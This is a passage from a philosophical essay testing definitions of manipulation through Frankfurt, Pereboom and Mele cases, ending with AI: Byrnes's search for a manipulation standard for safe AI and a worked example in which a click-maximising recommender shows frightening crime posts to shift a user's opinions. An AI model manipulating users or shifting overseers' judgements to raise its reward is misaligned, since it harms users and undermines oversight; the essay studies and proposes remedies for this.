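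If the neuroscientist could also have produced the opposite choice, his control over Frank is nearly complete. The chance that Frank makes the choice is close to 1 when the neuroscientist wants it and close to 0 when he wants the opposite. But his power in Dahl's sense is 0 on this occasion, because he did nothing and Frank would have made the same choice without him. It would be odd to say that he manipulated Frank. The criterion therefore has to require an actual influence and apply to what that influence brought about.

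Robyn Repko Waller proposed conditions in 2014 that include this requirement. On her account, a person deserves less blame or praise for an act than they otherwise would if three things are true:

1. Someone else effectively intends that the person do it.
2. That other party brings it about by intervening.
3. The person did not deliberately cause the other party to have this intention.

An intention is effective only if what the influencer intends happens. Waller leaves open whether it must also happen in the way the influencer intended. Suppose Irving calls Tonya to scare her out of a journey with an invented story, but she falls on her way to answer and stays home because of the fall. His intention is effective in the weaker sense, because she stays home, but not in the stronger sense, because his story isn't the reason she does.

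These conditions give plausible results in the cases so far. Frank keeps his full share of praise or blame because the neuroscientist never intervened. Sally has less, even if the psychologists are dead, because they intervened while alive. Ernie also has less, because Diana built him to perform a particular act. John Martin Fischer disagrees about Ernie. In *The Zygote Argument Remixed* (2011), he imagines an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who conceive a child with specific intentions about what he will do, and argues that these intentions are irrelevant to the son's responsibility thirty years later. Waller can answer that ordinary parents' intentions are rarely effective over thirty years, but this does not settle whether an effective intention would reduce the son's responsibility.

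Requiring an intention about the particular act creates a problem. In one of De Marco and Cyr's variations, the psychologists mean to make a woman named Hallie kill her neighbour Steve, but they go to the wrong address and operate on Sally, who kills George. Nobody intended Sally to do anything, so her responsibility is not reduced under Waller's conditions. De Marco and Cyr also doubt that Sally would have acted differently had the psychologists wanted her to, since they wanted nothing from her. But her conduct does depend on their aims in a looser sense. Had they planned to turn Hallie into a saint, they would have made the same mistake and turned Sally into one instead.

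### Carl's snacks and a friend's suggestion

Waller's conditions work less well for small influences. Carl has given up snacks, but subliminal messages give him urges to eat them. Each snack he eats because of the messages meets Waller's conditions, just as Ernie's act does. Yet Mele finds it implausible that how responsible Carl is for eating a snack should depend on whether the urge came from the messages or arose in the ordinary way.

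De Marco and Cyr then replace the messages with ordinary conversation. Carl's friend notices that he has been cranky and suggests that he eat a Snickers, which he does. The friend intended this, intervened by speaking, and succeeded, so Waller's conditions imply that Carl is less to blame for this snack too. Waller can say that the reduction is tiny, but his three conditions don't explain why it should be tiny for Carl and large for Ernie. De Marco and Cyr also suppose that Ernie and Bernie, his double who was conceived in the usual way, both act partly on a friend's suggestion. Both now meet the conditions, although many people would still think Ernie much less responsible than Bernie.

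Waller answers that Diana's intention has a far wider scope. By designing Ernie as she did, she dictated all his actions, while Carl's manipulator intends only a snack. De Marco and Cyr object that it is unclear why control over the rest of Ernie's life should make him so much less responsible for this one act, and that the case works equally well if Diana cares only about this act.

Measuring control by degrees distinguishes Carl's case from Sally's, but the result depends on whether one measures the effect of one message or of many. A single message has a 0.05 chance of causing Carl to eat a snack, and if the manipulator wanted him to abstain and sent nothing, that chance would be 0. By this measure, control over Carl is 0.05, while the psychologists' control over Sally is close to 1. But Carl has given up snacks for six months, or about 180 days. Daily messages over that period would lead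 him to eat about nine extra snacks, and if the chances are independent, he has only about one chance in ten thousand of resisting every time. If he would otherwise have kept his resolution, a manipulator who only wanted him to break it would be almost certain to succeed.

Suppose Carl takes nine out of ten of his friend's suggestions about food, and would hardly ever have eaten the suggested snack otherwise. The friend's control over whether Carl eats a given snack is then nearly 0.9, about eighteen times the control of the person using subliminal messages. Yet most people would call the messages manipulative and the suggestion harmless. If they are right, the amount of control is a poor guide to whether an influence is manipulative, even when it is a good guide to how much difference the influence makes.

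### Power that nobody uses

Waller's repair excludes the silent neuroscientist because he never intervened. In political philosophy, Philip Pettit has defended a view of freedom on which having a power like the neuroscientist's is objectionable even if it is never used. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt 2017) explains this view using the idea of alien control, which one party has over another when it has the power to influence that person's life and the person does not control that power. Pettit's view differs from the more familiar "negative" view of freedom, on which power that nobody uses leaves a person free. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. On Pettit's view the slave is still unfree, because he can do as he likes only because the master lets him.

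Schmidt compares control over people with riding a horse. A rider who wants to go left shortens the rein on that side. If the horse is already going left, the rider can do nothing and still be in control, because he would act if it turned. A rider with no destination can let the horse wander and still hold his control in reserve. The neuroscientist is like the rider whose horse is already going left, since Frank is already going to do what the neuroscientist wants. On Pettit's view Frank is therefore not free, though he may well be responsible for his choice. These judgements are compatible because Pettit is describing Frank's position in relation to another person, and Frankfurt is describing how a particular choice came about.

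Pettit also holds that interference does not always take freedom away. For example, someone who wants to eat less sugar might give their partner the key to the sweet cupboard, on the condition that they can have it back with a day's notice. The partner interferes whenever the cupboard is locked, but on terms set by the person who handed over the key.

Marianna Capasso applies this idea to manipulation in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection. She follows Pettit in treating manipulation as a kind of interference that misrepresents a person's options and leaves them forming their will "in the dark", in Pettit's words. Manipulation amounts to domination, another term for alien control, only when the target has no adequate means of checking and contesting it. On this account, someone can have the power to manipulate without manipulating anyone, and can manipulate without dominating. Pettit's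 idea is therefore more useful for judging who has too much power than for identifying manipulation, because if unused power were sufficient for manipulation, every gifted and trusted speaker would be manipulating everyone who might listen.

Whose aims a choice depends on still matters when people do use their power. Schmidt discusses retirement plans that enrol employees automatically unless they opt out. Many people keep the default, so an accidental default can affect them as strongly as one that an official chose. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Schmidt quotes, argue that the two cases still differ in an important way, because deliberate shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another". Counterfactual control captures this difference quite precisely, since only the official's default would have changed if somebody had wanted employees to save less. That doesn't mean the official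 manipulates them, particularly if the enrolment letter explains how to opt out and why the scheme exists.

### The teacher who would find another argument

Good teachers and doctors also adapt until they succeed. When a doctor thinks a patient needs an operation and he doesn't understand the figures, she draws a picture. If he is afraid of the anaesthetic, she explains how it works. Suppose that 90 in 100 of her patients accept an operation she recommends, and 15 in 100 go ahead with one she advises against. Her control appears to be 0.75, slightly more than Irving has over Tonya. She also meets Yaffe's condition, because she tracks her patient's responses to reasons and corrects him when he strays.

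Part of the answer is that the figure of 0.75 compares cases that differ in more than the doctor's aim, when only her aim should change. This doctor advises against an operation because the patient's condition is different. To measure her control, we would have to keep his condition the same and suppose that she wanted him to refuse an operation he needs. If she still gave only true and relevant reasons, fairly presented, perhaps 80 in 100 patients would accept the operation anyway, and her control would be only 0.10.

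In an example Schmidt mentions, patients are more likely to choose surgery when they hear that ninety of a hundred patients are alive after five years than when they hear that ten are dead. Both statements are true and describe the same result. A doctor who picks the version that favours her own preference can steer patients toward or away from surgery. A doctor who gives both versions loses most of that control.

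This correction works only if the doctor's honesty also stays fixed. Many patients trust their doctors enough to refuse a necessary operation if told to, and pupils will believe a teacher who says that seven eights are fifty-four. For a doctor or teacher willing to abuse this trust, the measure is high again. Keeping honesty fixed seems fair, since the question is whether the influence the doctor actually exerted was manipulative. But it restricts the means she can use to get her way, and the original criterion had no such restriction.

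Another possible addition is to vary what the target wants. A commenter in an online discussion of *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* gives the example of asking an AI for help buying shoes. If the customer would have ended up with blue shoes whatever they had initially preferred, the AI is probably manipulating them. By this test, the doctor isn't manipulating her patient if a patient who cared less about living longer, and more about avoiding months of recovery, would have reached a different decision with her help. The test works badly for the arithmetic teacher, whose pupils should all come to believe that seven eights are fifty-six whatever they would prefer. Another commenter replies that a shop might truthfully tell people it has only blue shoes in stock.

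Pettit's work suggests giving the target control over the influence. For example, a patient can ask for a second opinion, and a pupil can check the answer in a book. These safeguards matter, but the power to dismiss an influencer does not rule out manipulation. Othello was Iago's commander and could have sent him away at any time, but he had no reason to because he thought Iago was honest.

Adding a condition about what an influencer would do when good reasons run out best separates the doctor from Irving. The doctor would find another explanation, and if none convinced the patient, she would accept his refusal. Irving would move on to guilt or a false story. One could therefore say that an influencer manipulates a target when the target would have done something else had the influencer wanted something else, and when this control depends on means other than giving good reasons. This definition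 excludes the doctor, Carl's friend and the policeman, whom drivers have good reason to obey. It still includes the subliminal messages, although they give only slight control over any one snack. But it relies on the same distinction between good and bad ways of affecting a person's reasoning that the means criterion needed to exclude the honest salesperson, and counterfactual control does not supply that distinction.

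## A cause outside the person

The external-cause criterion counts an influence as manipulation when the source of the target's act lies outside the target. But every act has causes outside the person. A man takes an umbrella because of a weather forecast, and he wouldn't exist without his parents. If any outside cause were enough, his parents and the forecaster would both be manipulating him. The criterion therefore needs a way to pick out one of an act's many causes as its source. The most exact attempt comes from two philosophers replying to an argument about determinism that implies an ordinary person is no more the source of their actions than a puppet is.

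### Professor Plum and Ernie

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, published in 2001, is about Professor Plum, who kills Ms White for selfish reasons. As Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, describes it, Plum is in much the same frame of mind every time. He has no irresistible desire to kill, he acts in character, and he usually follows moral reasons when the selfish ones are weaker. Compatibilists, who believe that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, have often treated conditions like these as enough for responsibility. Only Plum's history varies:

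1. Neuroscientists created Plum and can control him by a radio-like device. They press buttons just before he starts to deliberate, which makes him reason selfishly.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum but can't control him directly. They programmed him in advance to weigh reasons selfishly.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to do anything about it.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe.

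Pereboom starts from the premise that the Plum controlled by buttons is not responsible for the killing. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next changes whether Plum is responsible. It follows that the normally raised Plum is not responsible either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic universe. According to Pereboom, the best explanation of all these verdicts is that Plum's act results from a deterministic process that traces back to factors beyond his control.

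A compatibilist might object that other people manipulated Plum in every case but the last. Pereboom answers by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by chance. If Plum still seems not to be responsible, manipulation by other people can't be what excuses him. The compatibilist could add that people aren't responsible for what machines make them do either, but Pereboom thinks the only reason to add this would be to save compatibilism. Matheson thinks the argument doesn't need to appeal to the best explanation, since the conclusion already follows if no step from one case to the next makes a difference.

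Alfred Mele's argument about Ernie takes one step, while Pereboom's takes three. It compares Ernie, whom the goddess Diana designed thirty years before his act, with Bernie, a double who was conceived in the ordinary way. If Ernie isn't responsible and the two don't differ in any relevant way, Bernie isn't responsible either.

These arguments are a problem for the external-cause criterion as well as for compatibilism. In a deterministic universe, the causes of every act trace back to something beyond the person's control. If that is enough to give an act an outside source, the criterion would count every act as manipulated, even though most would involve no manipulator.

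Some compatibilists reject the opening premise, a response philosophers call taking a hard line. Harry Frankfurt held that a person given a new character by a manipulator may still be fully responsible for what they then do, because only their present psychology matters. Michael McKenna, as De Marco and Cyr explain, runs Pereboom's sequence backwards. He argues that an open-minded person should start out undecided about whether the normally raised Plum is responsible and, if the steps really make no difference, should end up undecided about the Plum controlled by buttons.

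Other compatibilists take a soft line and identify a relevant difference between the manipulated person and the ordinary one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates the disagreement by comparing weight with sunburn. An object's weight doesn't depend on how the object came to have it, but a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. Whatever one thinks about responsibility, whether someone was manipulated depends on the cause, as it does with sunburn. Nobody could tell from the state of Sally's brain when she woke up whether psychologists or a storm had changed her values.

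### Reliability and stability

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias took a soft line in 2017. They wanted to show that the source of Ernie's act is Diana's decision, while the source of Bernie's is his own. They relied on interventionism, a theory on which one variable causes another if, in at least some circumstances, changing the first without changing its usual causes or the background conditions would reliably change the second. On this theory both Diana's decision and Ernie's own decision cause what he does, so Deery and Nahmias needed a way to compare causes.

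Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, examine the resulting definition in detail. Let Y be the act, X and W two of its earlier causes, and C the background conditions. The link from X to Y is stronger than the link from W to Y if and only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. Reliability: while C stays the same, the link from X correctly predicts Y for a wider range of settings of X than the link from W does for settings of W.
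2. Stability: the link from X continues to predict Y through a wider range of relevant changes in C than the link from W does.

The causal source of the act is whichever earlier cause has the strongest link to it.

A champion darts player's decisions about where to aim are reliably linked to where her darts land. She hits the triple twenty when she decides to, and if she had decided on the bullseye, she would probably have hit that. To illustrate stability, De Marco and Cyr borrow a comparison from the philosopher Marius Usher. One person is shot in the heart and another in the leg, with no medical help nearby. Both die, but a doctor's arrival would have been much more likely to save the one shot in the leg, so the link between that shot and the death is less stable.

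In Deery and Nahmias's version of the story, the act is keeping $500 from a lost wallet. We can illustrate the cases of Ernie and Bernie with invented numbers. Suppose that 100 background conditions count as relevant. In 57 of them, the difference is trivial, such as rain or a wallet of another colour, and the young man decides to keep the money and does. In another 40, something earlier in his life went differently, perhaps his best friend was more honest, and he decides to return the wallet and does. In the last three, something interrupts him after he has decided to keep the money, such as a police officer appearing or a text from his sister with news that makes him forget about the wallet.

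| Earlier cause | Conditions, out of 100, in which it predicts the act |
|---|---|
| Diana's decision (Ernie only) | 100 |
| The young man's own decision | 97 |
| His parents' decision to have a child | 57 |

Ernie's decision doesn't predict the act in the three interrupted cases, because he couldn't have known about the text before it arrived. Diana would have foreseen the text and designed the zygote differently, so her decision predicts the act every time, which makes her the source of what Ernie does. Bernie's own decision has the strongest link to his act. His parents' decision also caused the act but predicts it in far fewer conditions, because a different upbringing could have made him honest. This answers Pereboom's worry that in a deterministic universe everyone's acts have an outside source, because a remote cause can be part of a chain that made an act inevitable and still predict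 the act poorly once other things change.

Two weaknesses in the definition are also apparent from the numbers. First, it requires a stronger link to score higher on both stability and reliability. Diana scores higher than Ernie on stability, but they tie on reliability, because if either had decided that Ernie would keep the money, or that he would return it, he would have done so. Tierney and Glick reword the definition so that a link can still count as stronger despite a tie on one condition. Second, Diana's higher stability score depends entirely on the three interruptions. If we decided that they weren't relevant changes, she and Ernie would tie on stability too, and both would count as sources.

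Diana also has powers that no real manipulator could have. Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that even a goddess couldn't have them in a deterministic universe with physical laws like ours. They imagine someone setting off a chain of 5,000 dominoes that will light up a "Happy New Year" sign 500 seconds later. As the first domino falls, radiation from a solar flare leaves the sun, and it reaches the earth just in time to disable the switch. Nobody on earth could have known about the flare when the first domino fell, because no information travels faster than light. Diana's plan takes thirty years, which leaves time for many more unforeseeable events. If a burst of radiation left a star twenty light years away as she finished her work, it would arrive ten years before Ernie found the wallet.

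De Marco and Cyr reply that a manipulator doesn't need perfect prediction, because ordinary people control others and carry out long-term plans without it. They seem right about manipulation, but their point further weakens the external-cause criterion. When Irving uses charm and guilt to keep Tonya from taking a job abroad, his wish that she stay correctly predicts the outcome about 80 times in 100. Her own decision probably predicts what she does 97 times in 100, as Bernie's does. Tonya is therefore the source of her act on Deery and Nahmias's test, so the criterion implies that Irving hasn't manipulated her. It would also clear Iago, because his plot depended on a lost handkerchief, while Othello's resolve to kill needed very little else to lead to the killing. The criterion identifies Diana as a manipulator but misses almost everyone who manipulates people in ordinary life.

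### The crime boss and the hitman

The test has a further problem when one cause is more reliable and another is more stable. Tierney and Glick imagine a crime boss who hires an assassin to kill an enemy. The assassin decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday evening, and succeeds. Her decision is more reliably linked to the details of the murder, because if she had chosen another day or method, the murder would have changed accordingly. The boss could decide little more than whether to hire an assassin and which one. But his decision is more stably linked to the victim's death. An assassin killing for fun might not bother if she caught a cold, but a paid one will probably go ahead, and if she fails the boss can hire another.

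The definition doesn't specify how to weigh the two conditions against each other. Tierney and Glick try several ways of doing so and find a problem with each.

| Possible repair | Result for the murder | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Require the source to win on both conditions | Neither person is the source | Neither can be responsible for a murder that they planned and carried out |
| Require it to win or tie on either condition | Both are sources | Ernie ties with Diana on reliability, so he becomes a source too |
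| Let reliability decide | Only the assassin is the source | The boss escapes responsibility because he left the details to her |
| Let stability decide | Only the boss is the source | The assassin escapes, and in other cases a blameless thing or person becomes the source |
| Let being a source come in degrees | Both are sources, perhaps unequally | Ernie is as much a source as Bernie |

Tierney and Glick illustrate the trouble with stability using a car crash. A distracted driver hits a pothole, and the crash wouldn't have happened if he had been paying attention or if the road had been in good repair. But the pothole may predict the crash under a wider range of conditions than his distraction does. The pothole would then be the causal source, and the driver couldn't be responsible. Similarly, if a careful truck driver's vehicle made the crash worse, the truck driver could be the source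 and the distracted driver would be excused. Tierney and Glick conclude that the test is useful for finding where to intervene, since filling the pothole might be the best way to prevent another crash, but not for deciding whom to blame.

The idea that people can be sources of an action to different degrees looks more promising for defining manipulation than for assigning responsibility. Tierney and Glick object that Ernie's share in what he does would be the same as Bernie's, so Diana's presence wouldn't make Ernie any less responsible. But whether Ernie was manipulated depends on Diana's share, which is very large, and nobody has a comparable share in what Bernie does. A definition that allows degrees could also count Irving as manipulating Tonya to some extent.

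Even so, the crime boss would be a major cause of what the assassin does, and he hasn't manipulated her. He made her an open offer, and she accepted it for the money. The same is true of any employer whose staff would do the job even in bad weather because they are being paid. A person can be the main cause of someone's act and still have given them a good reason for it, so the external-cause criterion has the same problem with payment that the counterfactual-control criterion had with a friend's welcome suggestion about what to eat.

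### Luck, accidents and storms

De Marco and Cyr's case of the lucky surgeon poses the opposite problem. A beginner tries to turn a kind woman named Nelida into a killer and succeeds at the first attempt. She wakes up, reflects on her new values and kills her neighbour Juan. When the surgeon tries the operation on other people, most of them die on the table and the rest end up with strange conditions, such as an obsession with petting penguins. He would probably have failed with Nelida too if he had wanted her to kill someone else, or if conditions had been slightly different. Nelida is an excellent shot, so her decision is much more strongly linked to Juan's death than the surgeon's intention is.

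Deery and Nahmias's test therefore counts Nelida as the source. De Marco and Cyr object that she seems no more responsible than Sally, whose manipulators were experts. Deery and Nahmias are willing to accept that Nelida is more responsible than Sally, but it is much harder to accept that she was not manipulated. The surgeon rebuilt her character so that she would kill, and she did, so his lack of skill is no reason to deny that he manipulated her.

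In what De Marco and Cyr call accidental-result cases, unlike those of a lucky manipulator, the victim does something the manipulators never planned. In one, after Sally has killed George, another neighbour, Henry, sees her getting rid of the body. The new Sally is unwilling to leave a witness, so she kills him too. The psychologists neither intended nor foresaw this second murder. If Henry happened to pass her window at just the wrong moment, their decision is a poor predictor of his death, and the test would probably count Sally as the source of the killing. De Marco and Cyr find it strange to hold her responsible for killing Henry but not for killing George.

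This is less awkward for a definition of manipulation, as it was for the means criterion, but the test doesn't always exclude unintended effects. De Marco and Cyr suggest that Joe, who is washing dishes, could be the causal source of Rachel's cold shower without knowing that the kitchen tap diverts hot water from the bathroom. Unlike the means criterion, the external-cause criterion doesn't require a plan, so it could in principle apply to someone who unintentionally changes what another person does, if the causal link is strong enough.

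Two more of De Marco and Cyr's cases suggest that plans can still matter too much. In both, Mac is driving to his next target with a machine programmed to change people's values by radio signal. His truck hits a rumble strip, a coffee cup falls on the button, and the signal strikes Claudia, who is asleep on a passing bus. She goes home and kills her neighbour Pablo. In the first case, Mac was on his way to someone else, so hitting Claudia was a fluke and she counts as the source of the murder. In the second, Claudia was his target. He would have used the machine at her house if the cup hadn't fallen, so his decision has a stable link to Pablo's death and Mac counts as the source. The signal changes Claudia in the same way in both cases, and the verdicts differ because of what Mac would have done later if the cup hadn't fallen.

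The criterion can also be tested on natural forces, such as the storm that changes kind Natalie's values. The storm's link to the murder she then commits is fragile, since a slightly different storm would have had some other effect or none. Natalie therefore counts as the source of the murder under Deery and Nahmias's test, although many people would excuse her. They cite *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) as evidence that people are less inclined to excuse someone when no one else intended the act. In one of the study's stories, a drug makes a businessman desperate to kill someone. In another, a falling nut lands in his coffee and he flips over the table, killing the person opposite, because he would rather kill than be scalded. De Marco and Cyr object that the drug also changes the man's character far more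 than the nut does, which could explain the difference in people's judgements.

Nobody manipulated Natalie, whatever people think of her responsibility, so the criterion gives the right result in her case. It does worse with steadier natural causes. Deery and Nahmias allow that the noise of a lawnmower could be the causal source of someone's walking past a person in need. If an outside source were sufficient for manipulation, the noise would have manipulated the passer-by. The criterion must therefore also require that the source be an influencer, and we then need an account of what distinguishes an influencer from the surroundings.

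### An uncaused will

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI systems with brain-like motivations safe, argued in 2026 that the everyday idea of manipulation rests on a mistake about causes. People, at least in mainstream Western culture, tend to think of the self as causing things without itself being caused. Explaining what caused someone's choice can therefore make it seem as if the choice was not theirs. For example, Byrnes says that when he wants food, he might see himself as partly the puppet of ghrelin, a hormone his empty stomach releases.

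On this picture, a manipulated person's act traces back through their own will to someone else's. If Bob lies to Byrnes about what a button does and Byrnes presses it, people feel that the press ultimately came from Bob. But Bob's wish to have the button pressed has causes too, so the chain of causes doesn't stop with him. Byrnes concludes that this way of thinking doesn't correspond to anything in the world. He expects the problem to grow as AI systems get better at predicting people. To a system that understands a person well enough, even the person's deepest desires will look like effects of biology and circumstance, leaving no uncaused will to respect.

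Byrnes also thinks that people use "counsel" and "manipulation" partly to express approval and disapproval. People who become good at changing what others want usually call it inspiration or leadership, and *How to Win Friends and Influence People* has "influence" in its title, not "manipulate". This is plausible, but approval can't be the whole difference, and Byrnes doesn't claim that it is. Most people would approve of the FBI interrogator who plays on Tonya's emotions to find a bomb, and they could still call it manipulation.

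Byrnes then looks for a precise substitute that an AI could be built to respect. Max Harms proposes penalising any difference between what a person wants after dealing with the AI and what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. Harms acknowledges that this would discourage good influence along with bad, and Byrnes adds that even a plain fact can change what someone wants. Another possible standard is what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he doubts that such reflection has a definite result, and he doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it.

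Another proposal is for the AI to supply relevant information without trying to steer what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits ordinary intuitions well but would make the AI a bad teacher. Nobody can explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands it, and what people believe affects what they want. He also considers letting the AI learn from human judgements about which interactions are good, but worries that an AI with other goals could gradually shift those judgements. He currently guesses that manipulation has no precise definition useful for building safe AI.

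Harms replied that Byrnes had misjudged his proposal, which concerns a person's ultimate values, not their plans. Under it, an AI could still tell someone that a shop was closed, because this would change only where they went. He remained worried about an AI that changed his values by telling him a series of true facts. Another commenter argued that wanting something doesn't require an uncaused will. In control theory, a system controls for a result when it works to reduce the gap between that result and the current state, as a thermostat does with temperature. There is no contradiction in then asking what caused the system to control for that result.

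Deery and Nahmias's test provides a similar reply to Byrnes. Diana's decision can have causes and still be the source of what Ernie does, as long as none of those causes predicts his act as well as her decision does. So there is a coherent idea of an outside source, even if the everyday idea is confused. But the test gives the wrong verdicts about Irving, the crime boss and the lucky surgeon.

Some of the other replies don't mention a source at all. One commenter describes deception as telling people falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give them mistaken beliefs, which lead them to act in ways that suit the deceiver. This description covers the case of Bob and the button. Another commenter suggests holding a person's preferences fixed and asking whether the adviser truthfully describes what each plan would lead to. This test would also count Bob's lie as manipulation, and it would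 allow a doctor to change a patient's mind by explaining an operation. But it can't be applied to an influence that changes the person's preferences, such as the operation that turned Sally into a killer.

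## Intention, and what can stand in for it in a machine

Philosophers developed all three criteria for cases in which the influencer wants something, as Iago, Irving and the goddess Diana do. A chatbot may not want anything, and how much that matters depends on the criterion.

The means criterion requires the influencer to have an aim and a plan for achieving it. The counterfactual-control criterion also mentions what the influencer wants, but it needs only some feature of the influencer that could have been different. Suppose a system chooses which posts to show people, and engineers switch its target from clicks to reading time. If users then read long articles they would otherwise have skipped, their behaviour depends on the system's target, whether or not the system wants anything. We could replace Irving's aim with the target in the formula for control, and the measure would work as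 before. But by the same reasoning, a thermostat would control what office workers wear, since they take off their jumpers when someone turns it up, and it is more natural to say that the person who turns it up has the control.

The external-cause criterion doesn't mention an aim, so it needed an extra condition to exclude the noise of a lawnmower. But intentions may affect where people locate the source of an act. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw studied cases in which someone does something immoral under a constraint that a third party created. They conclude that the third party's intentions alter moral judgements by changing how people reason about causes. If so, people who ask where the source of an act lies may partly be asking who intended it.

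### Recklessness, and Joan's gifts

Even among people, manipulation may require less of an intention than Iago's. Marcia Baron holds that a manipulator must aim to get someone to do what she wants, but need not aim to manipulate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron thinks it is enough to have this aim and be reckless about how to achieve it, and the manipulator may not even be aware of the aim. Suppose Irving wants Tonya to turn down the job abroad and says whatever comes into his head. Some of it is true, some is exaggerated and some makes her feel guilty, and he never asks himself whether he is being fair. This would probably not count as manipulation on Renzo's account, which requires intentional interference with Tonya's reasoning, but it would on Baron's. Her account seems better here, since people who manipulate out of habit seldom plan it.

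In earlier work, Baron described manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how, and how much, a person tries to influence others. The opposite vice is doing too little to influence them, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home without a word. One objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that someone who keeps pressing rational arguments on a person who has asked them to stop is also guilty of excess, but isn't manipulating anyone. An account based on recklessness about methods handles this case better, because there may be nothing wrong with the arguments.

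Allen Wood doesn't think manipulation requires intention. According to Gerald Harrison's 2015 review of *Manipulation*, a collection to which Wood and Baron both contributed, Wood defines manipulation by its effect on the target, whose alternatives become less attractive without disappearing. Manipulation then doesn't require a manipulator, just as a falling tree can pin someone to the ground as firmly as an attacker could. Baron makes a related objection to Wood's view of coercion, arguing that coercion without a coercer is more naturally called force. Harrison adds that when a person threatens someone into crossing the road, the victim suffers a loss of dignity that a barking dog could not cause.

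Kate Manne's example of Joan, from *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive* (2014), falls between these views. Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention. In Manne's telling, Joan is plausibly trying to make them feel guilty, although she has no conscious intention of doing so. Manne also suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

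Philosophers who think manipulation requires conscious intention can deny that Joan manipulates anyone. But they would then have trouble accounting for small children, who sometimes seem manipulative before they are old enough to form complicated plans, and for some people with personality disorders, whose manipulation the nursing professor Len Bowers describes as integral to how they relate to others.

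Joan still has an aim of some kind. If her relatives began to visit every week and her gifts shrank to scarves and chocolates, we would have good evidence that the gifts had served a purpose. The guilt helps to explain the giving, even though Joan doesn't know it. A machine's behaviour could have a similar explanation.

### When an algorithm finds the method

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries different content, layouts and notifications and keeps whatever produces more of some target behaviour, such as buying a product or staying on a site. It could easily arrive at methods that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. If manipulation requires no intention, the algorithm manipulates people; otherwise it doesn't, however much its methods resemble Irving's. According to the encyclopedia, many people are likely to dislike both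 answers. As a compromise, Sven Nyholm suggests that such systems exert "manipulation-like" influence.

When a machine seems to manipulate people, its developer may not be the real manipulator. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a summary of work by Jessica Pepp and colleagues, describes a hypothetical Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. The engineer measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows Americans of all political views videos urging insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers are sympathetic, and others are repelled but can't stop watching. The engineer had no idea this would happen, so it is hard to say that the engineer was trying to manipulate them.

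The engineer did want people to keep watching. If the company didn't care how the algorithm achieved this, it fits Baron's description of a reckless manipulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar proposal, on which an algorithm is manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation. This proposal works well for careless companies, but it makes the verdict depend on the testing. The same videos would count as manipulating viewers if the engineer had skipped the safety checks, but not if the engineer had done them thoroughly and missed the problem.

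Pepp and colleagues prefer a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intention. They begin with influences that bypass a person's rational decision-making, but this includes too much. In their example, Daniel is newly sober and has left a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has bypassed his reasoning but hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues therefore add that the influence must be there partly because it tends to work in this way. A video recommendation algorithm can meet this condition if it shows videos partly because they keep people watching more than they would rationally choose to. The stranger doesn't meet it, because the effect on Daniel is no part of why the stranger looks like his former partner.

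The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as a view that technologies manipulate in a looser sense than people do, but the Cardiff University summary denies that calling technologies manipulative is metaphorical or imprecise. The added condition also fits Joan, whose gifts are explained partly by the guilt they cause. But it may still be too broad. Babies probably cry as they do partly because crying gets parents to respond before thinking, and few people would call a newborn manipulative.

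Michael Klenk defines manipulative influence by indifference to the target's reasons, but he treats whether the target is manipulated as a separate question. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* argues that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. On this view, people can be manipulated by technology regardless of its internal workings.

### Clicks, opinions and incentives

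Computer scientists have a more exact way to describe what a system's training favours. A causal influence diagram represents the system's situation as a set of nodes, with arrows running from causes to effects. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, explain its parts. A decision node marks where the system chooses, and a utility node marks what engineers train it to maximise. Structure nodes stand for other important variables. For a system that chooses posts and receives a reward for each click, one path through the diagram is:

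$$\text{posts shown} \;\rightarrow\; \text{user's opinions} \;\rightarrow\; \text{clicks}$$

Tom Everitt and colleagues define a system as having an instrumental control incentive for a variable when a path runs from the system's decision to its utility through that variable. The system here has this incentive for the user's opinions, because it can get more clicks by changing them.

In an invented example, the system shows a user three posts in a row, each about either gardening or crime. She clicks on 50 per cent of gardening posts. At first she clicks on only 40 per cent of crime posts, but seeing one frightens her, and after that she clicks on 90 per cent of them. Three gardening posts would bring an average of 1.5 clicks, while three crime posts would bring 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9, or 2.2. A system that maximises total clicks will therefore show her crime, although she started out preferring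 gardening.

A system that maximised only the next click would have kept recommending gardening content. Carroll and colleagues point out that longer horizons give a system more opportunities for manipulation, because addiction takes more than one step to develop. They find it ironic that large platforms were considering training for long-term results partly to reduce clickbait.

Ryan Carey and colleagues proposed a way to remove the incentive to change the user's opinions. Their system chooses posts by predicting what she would have clicked on if her opinions had stayed as they were, so changing them can no longer raise its score. In the example, three crime posts would count for only 3 × 0.4, or 1.2 clicks, so the system would show her gardening posts.

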